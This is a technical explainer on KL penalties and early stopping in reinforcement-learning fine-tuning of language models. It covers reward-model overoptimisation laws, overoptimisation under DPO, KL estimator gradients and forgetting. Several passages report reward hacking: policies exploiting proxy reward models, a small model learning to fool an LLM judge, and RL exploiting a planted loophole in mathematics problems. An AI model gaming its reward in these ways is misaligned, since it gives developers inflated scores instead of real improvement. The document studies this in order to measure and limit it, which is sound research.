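Some developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with a recent copy of the model, as in the 2025 method *Prolonged Reinforcement Learning* (ProRL). According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to include ProRL, standard RLVR stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated divergence from a fixed reference eventually dominates the objective. Resetting the reference removes the penalty for that divergence.

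*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a run whose scores on competitive programming problems dropped sharply when training continued with the same settings. In other cases, gains levelled off while the KL divergence suddenly rose. Resetting the reference policy and the optimiser's running averages restored stability and allowed further improvement. Because the researchers reset both at once, it is unclear how much of the recovery came from the new reference policy.

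Each reset of the reference model starts a new budget because the penalty then measures distance only from the new reference and no longer counts the model's earlier changes. Many policies that were outside the old limit are now within K nats of the new reference.

When each round's budget is measured from the previous round's policy, the divergence from the original base model can grow much faster than the sum of the budgets. With a Gaussian reward and 2 nats per round, each round can raise the average reward by 2σ. After four rounds the gain is 8σ and the policy is 32 nats from the original base model, although the budgets sum to 8 nats. A single budget of 8 nats would have allowed a gain of only 4σ. The square-root bound still holds, but only if K is the divergence from the original base model.

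Rare behaviours benefit even more. Starting from one in a million, a budget of 1 nat can raise a behaviour's probability to 9.5%. After a reset, another nat can raise it to about 68%, and after a second reset, less than 0.4 nats can make it certain. Three rounds that each stay within 1 nat can therefore take the policy 13.8 nats from where it began. If the model has already begun to exploit the reward model when developers reset the reference, the penalty then pulls it towards a policy that also exploits the reward model. To know how far a model has moved in total, developers need to keep the original base model and measure divergence from it.

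## How does the intended reward change as the policy moves away from the base model?

When a policy optimises an imperfect proxy, the intended reward usually rises at first, peaks and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Researchers call this fall overoptimisation. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Stiennon and colleagues saw the pattern in people's ratings of summaries. Gao and colleagues later traced it closely enough to fit equations that predict the position and height of the peak from two numbers.

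### Measuring against a gold reward model

Measuring the whole curve with human judges would take a very large number of comparisons, so Gao and colleagues used a model to stand in for the intended reward. This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always counting the response it scored higher as better. They held out 10% of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest.

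The policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 or 6 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations of how to follow instructions. The team optimised them against a proxy with best-of-n or PPO and recorded the gold score throughout. They ran PPO without a KL penalty except in one experiment, where the penalty affected the gold score much as early stopping would. They rescaled the gold scores to give the starting policy a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so a score of 1 is one standard deviation above the starting average.

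One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and that answer had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy scored an answer about a tornado highest, at 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34. Out of 30,000, the proxy scored an answer about a pothole highest, and its gold score was 0.55. The gold score jumps around like this on a single prompt and follows a smooth curve only when averaged over many prompts.

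The experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not any gap between the gold model and what people want. The labels Ziegler and colleagues used seemed to favour copied sentences. A gold model trained on such labels would favour them too, and its score could keep rising after real quality had begun to fall. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models tend to be correlated with one another, so the synthetic results may not carry over to human judgement.

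### The two laws and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. After trying several formulas, Gao and colleagues settled on these for the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

RL: R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

The coefficients a and b are positive numbers fitted to the data separately for each method and proxy. The term ad grows with the square root of the KL divergence, as the bound σ√(2K) does. The term containing b eventually outgrows it.

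For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the reward peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). (A figure caption in the paper mislabels the distance a/(2b) as the maximum score.) The gain returns to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

For RL, the slope is a − b ln d − b, which is zero when ln d = a/b − 1, so the peak lies at

d = exp(a/b − 1).

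At that point a − b ln d equals b, so the peak reward is b times d. The gain returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

The following table uses invented coefficients, a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n and a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 for RL:

| KL (nats) | d | Gain from best-of-n | Gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
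| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.29 |
| 25 | 5 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | – | 1.48 (peak) |
| 100 | 10 | – | 1.39 |

Best-of-n cannot reach the last two rows in practice, since 54.6 nats would take about 10²⁴ responses. The RL curve is very flat near its peak, so a developer who stops at 25 nats instead of 54.6 loses only 6% of the gain.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The law predicted the new gold scores well. For RL, they fitted the law to the early part of each run and compared its predictions with the rest. This is a weaker test because they had already seen the later data when they chose the formula.

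Neither formula can hold at every distance. The RL law has an infinite slope at d = 0, which contradicts the square-root bound. That bound limits any policy's gain to 1.41d if gold scores under the base policy are Gaussian with a variance of 1. With the invented coefficients, the RL law exceeds this limit below about 0.0003 nats, and with real coefficients it could fail sooner. Gao and colleagues tried replacing ln d with ln(1 + d), which makes the slope at zero finite, but this was much worse at predicting later scores. At large distances, both laws fall without limit, but a policy's average score cannot be lower than its worst response's score.

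### What the coefficients measure

Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are Gaussian. When we select responses with high proxy scores, part of what we select is noise. The expected gain in gold reward is then the following share of the gain in proxy reward:

variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise).

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. For example, when both are 1, the exponential tilt raises the proxy score by 2d and the gold score by d. This kind of noise makes the gold curve less steep but never makes it fall, so it cannot explain a peak.

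Gao and colleagues therefore measure noise as the slope of the proxy's curve minus a. The coefficient a alone would not work, because it also depends on how widely the gold scores vary. The difference between the slopes is only a rough measure, since the proxy scores rose roughly in proportion to d but no formula the team tried fitted them well.

They attribute b mostly to the proxy's failures outside its training distribution. If longer answers are always better in the proxy's training data, it may learn to reward length without limit. A policy that optimises the proxy can then write answers longer than any in that data, even when the extra length no longer helps. The further the policy moves from the base model, the more of its responses are ones for which the patterns the proxy learned do not hold.

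This explanation of b is plausible, but the curve fits do not test it directly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that noise with a different distribution could also produce a peak. For example, if a few responses have enormous positive errors, strong optimisation will mostly select those responses. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the laws might break down for models that could.

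### The effects of proxy size, data and policy size

With the data and the policy held fixed, larger proxies gave higher gold scores. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For RL, the coefficient a was the same for every proxy, and only b fell as the proxy grew. Small reductions in b move the RL peak a long way because its position depends exponentially on a/b. In the invented example, lowering b from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 55 nats to 403 and doubles the reward there, from 1.5 to 3.0. A modest error in estimating b therefore leads to a large error in the predicted peak.

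More preference data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, though the coefficients followed no simple trend. (Aouad and colleagues have since fitted a law for how the peak grows with data.) Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data did not help. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons left the proxy's held-out loss at 0.684, close to the 0.693 of random guessing, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

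Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same held-out loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this. If they are right, developers could use held-out loss to judge how robust a proxy is before training a policy against it.

Policy size mattered less than the researchers had expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. But both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. They tried only these two sizes, so a trend could exist outside that range.

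### Why KL cannot compare methods

RL needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and it moved much further from the base model before overoptimising. Best-of-n only reweights the base model's responses by their proxy scores, and for Gaussian rewards it achieves almost the largest gain possible at its KL divergence. RL changes the weights, which can alter a model's wording in ways that add to the divergence but affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward.

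A divergence of 10 nats could therefore be past the peak in intended reward for best-of-n and well before it for RL, as in the invented table. A developer who finds a safe limit with best-of-n, which takes little compute to test, cannot simply apply it to an RL run. Gao and colleagues did find clean and consistent trends with KL within a single method.

RL and best-of-n looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score instead of KL. They still differed in that RL at first needed a larger increase in proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but went on to reach a higher one.

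### Refreshing the reward model

If the gold reward falls because the policy has moved beyond where the proxy is reliable, new data from the current policy should help. In iterated reward modelling, developers pause training, collect comparisons of the latest policy's responses, train a new proxy on them and then resume. Gao and colleagues used the RL law to predict the benefit.

Suppose a run covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a fresh proxy. Each round covers a distance of d/k and gains

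(d/k) [a − b ln(d/k)].

Adding up the k rounds gives

R(d) = d(a − b ln d + b ln k).

Refreshing the proxy therefore adds b d ln k. In the invented RL example, dividing a run of 25 nats into four rounds doubles its gain, from 1.39 to 2.78. The peak also becomes k times as high and k times as far away in d, or k² times as far in KL. The loss from noise remains, because the fresh proxies are as noisy as the first.

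The prediction assumes that distances add up from round to round, as they would if every round moved the policy in the same direction. It also assumes that a and b stay the same, which requires each new proxy to be as good on its own policy's responses as the first proxy was. This could become harder as the responses improve and differ less in quality.

Each round also requires about the same amount of new data, so k rounds use k times as many comparisons as one round. A single proxy trained on all of those comparisons would probably also do better than the original. Part of the predicted benefit therefore comes from having more data and would not appear if developers divided a fixed number of comparisons among the rounds.

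The formula also fails when k is very large, because each round is then in the region near zero where the RL law breaks down. In the example, the predicted gain exceeds the square-root bound at about 290 rounds. Gao and colleagues did not run the iterated procedure and left its assumptions for others to test.

### Direct preference methods

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it is less obvious that it should overoptimise. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same preference pairs. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β. Instead of a gold score, they used a win rate, the share of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in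 the dataset.

Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With looser limits, models did best after only a quarter of the data, and further training made them worse. DPO and SLiC showed similar declines when used to train a Gemma 2 model on dialogue.

The RL law fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the square root of KL, has the shape of the best-of-n law and fitted about as well as the RL law. The results support measuring distance by d, but they do not show that the logarithm in the RL law is right. Neither formula could hold far beyond the peak, because a win rate cannot fall below zero.

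The cause may differ from that in ordinary RL. DPO's loss depends only on how much the policy has raised one response in a pair relative to the other, so it doesn't directly limit the probability of responses outside the data. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a prompt with three possible responses and two contradictory labels, A over B and B over A. The loss is at its minimum whenever the policy treats A and B alike. A policy that chooses each of them half the time reaches this minimum, but so does one that puts nearly all its probability on C, which appears in neither comparison.

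The 1-billion-parameter models overoptimised almost at once, and the larger ones were less prone to it. Policy size had only a weak effect in the earlier study, but in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, because β times its log-ratio to the base policy acts as the reward. A larger DPO policy is therefore also a larger proxy, and larger proxies were more robust in the earlier study too.

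### Later results with stronger models

Aouad and colleagues repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and n up to 8,192. They recorded the peak gold reward for each proxy but did not refit the two laws. They also examined the gold model's scores for 8,192 responses to each of four prompts. None of the four distributions was quite Gaussian, since all had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. Formulas that assume Gaussian rewards may therefore overstate how much selection can gain.

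Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, moved the experiment to creative writing. Their proxies were language models that read two stories and named the better one. Some gave only a verdict, and others first wrote out their reasoning. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on votes for Reddit stories, and it agreed with 79% of the votes on held-out stories. The team trained policies with online DPO, in which the proxy judges new pairs of stories from the current policy. They then gave each policy two ratings based on head-to-head comparisons, as in chess, one using the gold judge's verdicts and the other using the proxy's.

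In one run, a 4-billion-parameter policy was trained against a reasoning judge of the same size. Between steps 320 and 460, the proxy's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The gold rating moved by 76 points in the last ten steps, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

The reasoning judges were more accurate than the verdict-only judges on a fixed set of story pairs, but policies trained with them reached a lower peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. These policies also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained with verdict-only judges. This counts against using held-out accuracy to predict how well a proxy will stand up to optimisation. The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of judge had different training and the gold judge was itself verdict-only. When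 a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred those from the verdict-only runs in 42, close to an even split.

With reasoning judges, larger policies reached their highest gold rating in fewer steps. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320, and the two smaller policies near the end of training. Gao and colleagues compared peaks by KL divergence, so both findings can be true if larger policies reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps.

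### Curves without a peak

Some runs never reach the falling part of the curve. Rafailov and colleagues saw little or no overoptimisation with IPO at 6.9 billion parameters, where the method controlled the KL divergence better. In the creative-writing study, two 4-billion-parameter policies trained with 8-billion-parameter judges had their highest gold ratings at step 460, about where the measurements ended, so longer runs might have shown a later peak.

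Raychev and colleagues also varied β from 0.1 down to 0.002 with a verdict-only judge. Lower values generally produced higher gold ratings, and in the part of the data with KL readings, the peak rating rose from 357 to 1,122. Over this range, tightening the limit only reduced the improvement. The runs lasted 260 steps, so a decline could have come later. The team tried exploratory fits in KL but did not use them as evidence, because the stored KL readings had been smoothed and otherwise processed in ways they could not fully reconstruct.

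If the proxy reward equals the intended reward, the curve has no peak. RL with verifiable rewards comes closest to this case. Lambert treats it as a separate stage from preference tuning, which often relies on a proxy reward model and noisier data. But automatic checks can also have flaws. Deng and colleagues planted a loophole in mathematics problems, and ordinary RL exploited it until the true reward fell to zero.

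Even an exact check may measure only part of what developers want. In Yue and colleagues' Omni-MATH runs, first-attempt accuracy rose during training while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. A developer who wanted first-attempt accuracy would have kept training long after one who wanted the model to solve as many different problems as possible had stopped.

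## Does a KL penalty do more than stopping early?

In one experiment, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty improved the intended reward, measured by a gold score, no more than early stopping would have. They trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy of the same size, using several values of the KL coefficient β. Larger coefficients made the KL divergence level off sooner, and the gold score levelled off with it. But when they plotted the gold score against KL, all the runs followed the same curve, so stopping an unpenalised run at the right KL would have given the same gold score as any of the penalties.

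At a given KL, penalised runs had higher proxy scores than unpenalised runs, but their gold scores were not measurably higher, so the gap between the two scores was wider. This is why the paper's other RL experiments had no penalty.

They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), and they mostly kept PPO's defaults. PPO also limits each update, even in the runs without a KL penalty. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they did not know why.

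### Two routes from the same base model

With a fixed β, the objective has a single best policy, the exponential tilt, and a run that reaches it stays there. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a theorem for the closely related entropy bonus, which amounts to a KL penalty towards a uniform policy. With a suitable constant learning rate, the natural policy gradient algorithm approaches the unique optimum at a linear rate, meaning the remaining error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. Without a penalty, the policy keeps moving towards the top-scoring responses, and early stopping halts it before it gets there.

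Whether the stopped policy matches a tilt depends on the optimiser. Take a single prompt and a model that stores a separate logit (an unnormalised log-probability) for each response. Natural policy gradient uses the step F⁻¹g described earlier, which here raises each logit at the rate r(y) − r̄, where r̄ is the policy's current mean reward. After training for a time t, the learning rate times the number of steps, each log-probability has grown by t × r(y) plus a constant shared by all responses. The policy is therefore

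π_t(y) = π₀(y) exp(t r(y)) / Z,

which is the exponential tilt with β = 1/t. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove the same result for problems with many successive decisions. In this setting, stopping early and training to the end with a penalty give exactly the same policy. As with the L2 penalty on weights, the matching strength is the reciprocal of the training time. The proof assumes exact gradients, continuous training and a separately adjustable probability for every action.

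Ordinary gradient ascent raises each logit at the rate π(y)[r(y) − r̄] instead. The extra factor of π(y) means that responses the model already produces often are reinforced faster. Suppose the base model gives a wrong answer A 90% of the time and two correct answers, B and C, 8% and 2% of the time. The proxy gives A a reward of 0 and both correct answers a reward of 1. We can follow the two routes and compare them at equal KL:

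| Policy | A | B | C | Mean proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 90.0% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 0.10 |
| 1 nat, penalty with β = 0.33 | 31.1% | 55.1% | 13.8% | 0.69 |
| 1 nat, no penalty, stopped early | 32.6% | 62.8% | 4.6% | 0.67 |
| 2 nats, penalty with β = 0.19 | 4.9% | 76.1% | 19.0% | 0.95 |
| 2 nats, no penalty, stopped early | 7.3% | 89.9% | 2.8% | 0.93 |

The penalised policies keep B four times as likely as C, as in the base model. Without the penalty, B's lead over C grows during training, and C eventually becomes less common again even though its reward is as high as B's. If people prefer C for some reason the proxy doesn't measure, the penalty gives a much better result than early stopping at the same KL, but early stopping does slightly better if they prefer B.

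The penalised policies also earn more proxy reward at each distance, because no policy at the same KL can earn more than the tilt. This may explain the higher proxy scores in Gao and colleagues' penalised runs. A penalty discourages changes in wording that increase KL without increasing reward. The theory doesn't guarantee that the extra proxy reward is real improvement, but we would expect some of it to be if the proxy were simply the gold score plus independent Gaussian noise. The flat gold scores suggest that the extra reward came mostly from the proxy's errors, or that any real gain was too small to measure.

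Language model training doesn't exactly match either ordinary gradient ascent or natural policy gradient. Responses share weights, so reinforcing one changes the probabilities of many others, and Adam rescales the gradients. PPO's clipping lets a rare token's probability grow by the same factor per round as a common one's, which may bring PPO closer to natural policy gradient than to ordinary gradient ascent. If so, early stopping and a KL penalty would be more alike under PPO than they are in the table.

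### The penalty as a reward for each token

Written out token by token, the penalised reward for a response is

r(y) + β Σ ln π₀(y_t) − β Σ ln π(y_t),

where each probability is conditional on the prompt and the tokens so far. The first sum rewards tokens that the base model considers likely. The second rewards tokens that the current policy considers unlikely, which keeps its output varied.

Suppose two phrasings get the same proxy reward and the current policy uses them equally often, but the base model assigns one of them 100 times the probability of the other. With a KL coefficient β of 0.05, the phrasing more likely under the base model scores 0.05 × ln 100, or 0.23, higher. The penalty accumulates across tokens. If a reply contains 100 tokens that are each ten times less likely under the base model than under the current policy, their total penalty is 11.5, far larger than a correctness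 reward of 1.

Unlike a KL penalty, early stopping adds no reward for staying close to the original model. It limits how long unusual habits have to develop, but it doesn't reverse any that develop early in the run. A KL penalty keeps discouraging a habit for as long as training continues, unless the habit raises the proxy reward enough to outweigh the penalty. The penalty therefore affects what the model writes as well as how far the policy moves.

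The penalty usually applies to any reasoning the model writes before its answer. In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that a KL penalty changed how models' written reasoning related to their actions.

### When the code applies a different penalty

Training code has to estimate the KL divergence from samples, and some common ways of doing so don't apply the intended penalty. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examined two estimators, called K1 and K3 (the names have nothing to do with the KL budget K). For each sampled token, with ρ = π₀/π,

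K1 = −ln ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ.

K1 and K3 both give the right KL on average. In the first example, where fine-tuning moved two responses from 90% and 10% to 50% each, K1 is −0.588 for A and 1.609 for B, while K3 is 0.212 for A and 0.809 for B. Both average 0.511 nats, but K3 varies less and is never negative, so many developers prefer it.

A KL estimator that gives the right value can still give the wrong gradient. KL is an average over responses that the policy generates, so changing the weights changes both the estimate for each response and how often the policy produces that response. If the code subtracts the estimate from the reward, training accounts only for the change in how often the policy produces each response, whereas if the code puts the estimate in the loss and differentiates it directly, training accounts only for the change in the estimate.

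For K1, the first effect averages to zero because probabilities add up to 1. K1 in the reward therefore has the correct gradient, while K1 in the loss applies no penalty on average and only adds noise. K3 in the loss, which GRPO made popular, has the gradient of forward KL at each token instead of reverse KL. K3 in the reward has the correct gradient minus the forward KL gradient.

The same two-response example shows how much this matters. The base model gives B a probability of 10%, and the table lists how strongly each version pulls B back towards that value (the slope of the penalty with respect to B's probability, at β = 1):

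| Current probability of B | K1 in reward (correct) | K1 in loss | K3 in loss | K3 in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 4.4 | 0 | 8.9 | −4.5 |

K3 in the loss is too weak near the base model and too strong far from it. K3 in the reward is weaker still at first, and once B's probability passes about 73%, it pushes the policy further from the base model. Adding the last two columns gives the correct one, so a developer can fix K3 by putting it in both places. (This works only when the responses come from the current policy.)

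### What happened in training

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems. They checked each answer automatically and tried KL coefficients from 0.05 to 1. K3 in the reward made both models collapse partially or completely at every coefficient. K1 in the loss made some runs unstable, but the stable Qwen runs performed about as well as runs with no penalty, as the theory predicts. When the team made four updates from each batch of responses instead of one, Qwen collapsed at every coefficient.

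The other two versions were stable. After 250 steps, Qwen's accuracy on two mathematics tests and three college science tests was:

| Test | K1 in reward, β = 0.05 | K3 in loss, β = 0.05 | K1 in reward, β = 0.1 | K3 in loss, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 64.0% | 61.3% | 61.4% | 58.8% |
| MATH² | 36.4% | 33.7% | 34.6% | 32.0% |
| Physics | 50.8% | 42.9% | 41.9% | 35.0% |
| Chemistry | 43.1% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 28.6% |
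| Biology | 64.7% | 52.5% | 51.7% | 42.5% |

K1 in the reward did better in every comparison at the same β. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage was 6% on the mathematics tests and 19% on the science tests, which were outside the training subject. For Llama, the advantage was larger in mathematics (16%) than in science (4%). Shah and colleagues conclude that versions with correct gradients should be the default.

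The middle two columns suggest that K3 in the loss may have done worse mainly because it restrained the policy more at the same β. On every test there, K3 in the loss at β = 0.05 scored within about two points of K1 in the reward at β = 0.1, and lower coefficients gave better results with both methods. Forward KL also stayed lower with K3 in the loss, which fits this explanation. The strength of the restraint doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, though, because Llama scored 46.2% on MATH500 with K1 in the reward at β = 0.1, against 41.9% with K3 in the loss at β = 0.05. Comparing the methods at equal KL would help show how much of K1's advantage came from a better gradient and how much from a looser limit.

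A further test on Qwen supports the theory about gradients more directly. With β = 0.1 and 150 steps, the team put K3 in both the loss and the reward, which makes its gradient correct. Compared with K3 in the loss alone, this raised accuracy from 37% to 45% in physics, from 28% to 41% in chemistry and from 44% to 59% in biology. On MATH500 the difference was only about one point.

These results don't settle whether each token's penalty should include the divergence at later tokens. Zhang and Ba recommended the simpler version, which counts only the divergence at the token itself. Putting K3 in the loss also switches from reverse to forward KL, so the comparison changes two things at once.

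### Comparisons with and without a penalty

In Shah and colleagues' stable runs with fresh responses, lower KL coefficients, including β = 0, led to higher accuracy over the same number of steps. With an automatic check as the reward, the penalty mostly slowed the model's improvement. Ackermann and colleagues also found lower accuracy with a penalty when they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with rule-based rewards. The model reached 52.1% without a penalty and 44.2% with one.

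The penalty was more useful when training was unstable. To save time, large training runs often generate responses with an older copy of the policy while the latest one is being updated. Shah and colleagues tried this with a long delay, training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on a number puzzle called Countdown. Without a penalty, training became unstable. With a coefficient of only 0.005, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both kept it stable, although neither has an exactly correct gradient when the responses come from an older policy. Early stopping could have saved a checkpoint from before training became unstable, but it would have missed the improvement from further training.

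The closest test of a penalty against early stopping with a learned reward comes from Ackermann and colleagues' instruction-following experiments. They stopped runs with and without a penalty early, according to the win rate during training. The models did better with a penalty at all three sizes tested (0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters). The smallest model finished with a win rate of 16.9% with a penalty and 12.8% without, and 12.8% was also its win rate before RL. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 27.6% with a penalty and 21.7% without.

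This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, but differences between the experiments could explain it. Ackermann and colleagues made one update per batch, which reduces their algorithm to an ordinary policy gradient, so their unpenalised runs lacked the PPO clipping that restrained all of Gao and colleagues' runs. They also searched for the best penalty strength at each model size, which gave the penalised runs more chances to do well. And they did not compare the runs at equal KL, so the penalised policies may have ended at a distance where the unpenalised ones would also have scored well.

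Their results with a language model as judge are less informative about early stopping. In the unpenalised run with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on test problems peaked early and then fell as the model learned to fool the judge. A developer tracking that accuracy could have stopped near the peak, but the judge's scores alone would have given no reason to stop, because they rose sharply.

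Early stopping also applies a single stopping time to every kind of prompt. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a model on mathematics without a penalty, accuracy on the questions that were initially hardest for it rose from 11.7% to 15.2% by step 250, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. On the easiest questions, accuracy rose from 87.0% at step 250 to 87.9% at step 1,000. Any stopping time would have meant slightly lower accuracy than was possible on one group or the other. A KL penalty also applies a single β to every prompt, but if the penalised run reaches its optimum, the final model doesn't depend on how quickly it learned each one.

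### When either will do

Early stopping can replace a penalty if training is stable without one, if the two methods reach similarly good policies at the same KL, and if the developer can tell when to stop. Gao and colleagues' experiment met all three conditions, since they had a gold score throughout. Stopping early then takes less compute, because one run produces checkpoints at many KL distances, while each new β requires another run. The choice of KL estimator also no longer affects training.

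A KL penalty is harder to replace with early stopping when responses come from an outdated policy, when nobody can measure the intended reward during the run, or when it matters which of several equally high-scoring responses the model gives. The developer still has to choose β, and a poor choice can leave a fully converged policy well past the peak in intended reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL regularisation a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage a flawed proxy can do without correcting the proxy. Early stopping also limits the damage without correcting the proxy.

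## Which behaviour does a tight budget favour among those that score well?

Many policies can earn the same proxy reward, so the reward alone does not determine what a model learns. A limit on distance from the base model favours the high-scoring policies nearest to it. This often preserves abilities that training does not test. However, the nearest high-scoring policy may be a crude shortcut, or it may change everything the model does when only one area needed to change.

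### The nearest perfect score

Suppose a correct response earns 1 and any other response earns 0, and the base model is correct with probability p. Every policy that is always correct earns the maximum, and for any such policy,

KL(π‖π₀) = ln(1/p) + KL(π‖π₀ given a correct response).

The first term is the same for all of these policies. The second is zero only for the base policy conditioned on being correct. The exponential tilt also converges to this policy as β approaches zero.

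Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, built a toy task in which many policies are perfect. A small network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so for an image of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Suppose the base model gives each even digit a probability of 18% and the odd digits 10% between them. Three perfect policies for this image are:

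| Policy | KL from the base (nats) |
|---|---|
| Each even digit 20% of the time | 0.11 |
| 0 or 4, half the time each | 1.02 |
| Always 0 | 1.71 |

One version of the supervised training labelled every even image 0, and another labelled even images with a random mix of 0 and 4. RL rewarded any digit of the right parity.

### Forgetting and distance

The toy network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and Shenfeld and colleagues measured how much of that ability it lost while training on digits. At the same accuracy on digits, the network lost less of that ability with RL than with supervised training.

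They found the same difference in larger models. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. RL rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. They trained dozens of language models with different settings, then compared the best trade-offs each method reached between the new task and old abilities. The old abilities included general knowledge and programming for the language models, and opening and closing drawers for the robot. RL left these abilities almost intact, while supervised training weakened them as it improved the new task, most steeply when that task was mathematics. Supervised models of 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off on chemistry.

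In the toy task, a single curve related forgetting to the KL divergence on the new task, whichever method had trained the network. A quadratic in KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy task and 71% in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remainder in the language models to measurement noise and note that the errors average zero, but this is true of any least-squares fit with a constant term.

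This "forgetting law" uses forward KL, KL(π₀‖π), while the usual penalty uses reverse KL. The direction made little difference in the toy task, where reverse KL had an R² of 0.93. Measures of weight change had much lower R² values, between 0.34 and 0.58, in line with Joshi and colleagues' results.

Mukherjee and colleagues had reported that RL seems to leave most weights unchanged, and Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether rounding explains this. When they trained with 32-bit numbers instead of bfloat16, performance was identical but the updates were no longer sparse, so the sparsity came from rounding, at least in their setting.

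### The oracle labels

If distance from the base model determines forgetting, supervised training should cause little forgetting when its labels come from the nearest perfect policy. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated that policy for each image in the toy task and drew labels from it. They defined it using forward KL, which is infinite for every perfect policy because the base model sometimes gives wrong answers. If we instead let the policy's error rate shrink towards zero, both directions of KL give the same labels, drawn from the base policy conditioned on a correct answer.

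Supervised training on these "oracle" labels caused even less forgetting than RL. In another test, supervised training on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off. RL's advantage therefore seems to come from the distribution it learns, and supervised training can have the same advantage with suitable data.

The paper also offers a theorem to explain why RL stays close to the starting policy, π₀. Policy gradient training converges to the perfect policy with the lowest KL(π‖π₀), this time in the usual direction, among those the model can represent. The proof treats each round of training as two steps: keep the correct responses from the current policy, then refit the policy to them. It also assumes that the available policies form an exponential family, which is mathematically convenient but generally not true of neural networks, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge.

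The refitting step is also a strong assumption. With a separate logit for each response, one complete refit reaches the nearest perfect policy immediately, but small steps of ordinary gradient ascent may never reach it. In the earlier example, where the correct answers B and C start at 8% and 2%, gradient ascent keeps increasing B's lead and approaches a policy that always answers B. That policy is 2.53 nats from the base model, while the nearest perfect policy is 2.30 nats away. The theorem makes it plausible that RL stays fairly close to the base model, but it does not show that ordinary RL finds the closest solution.

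### The role of on-policy data

RL differs from supervised training in two ways that could explain its smaller divergence. It trains on the model's own current responses, and it lowers the probability of bad responses as well as raising that of good ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately on the chemistry task and found that the source of the responses mattered more than the negative examples. An on-policy method that learned only from correct responses behaved like ordinary RL, while a method that used good and bad responses from other models behaved like supervised training.

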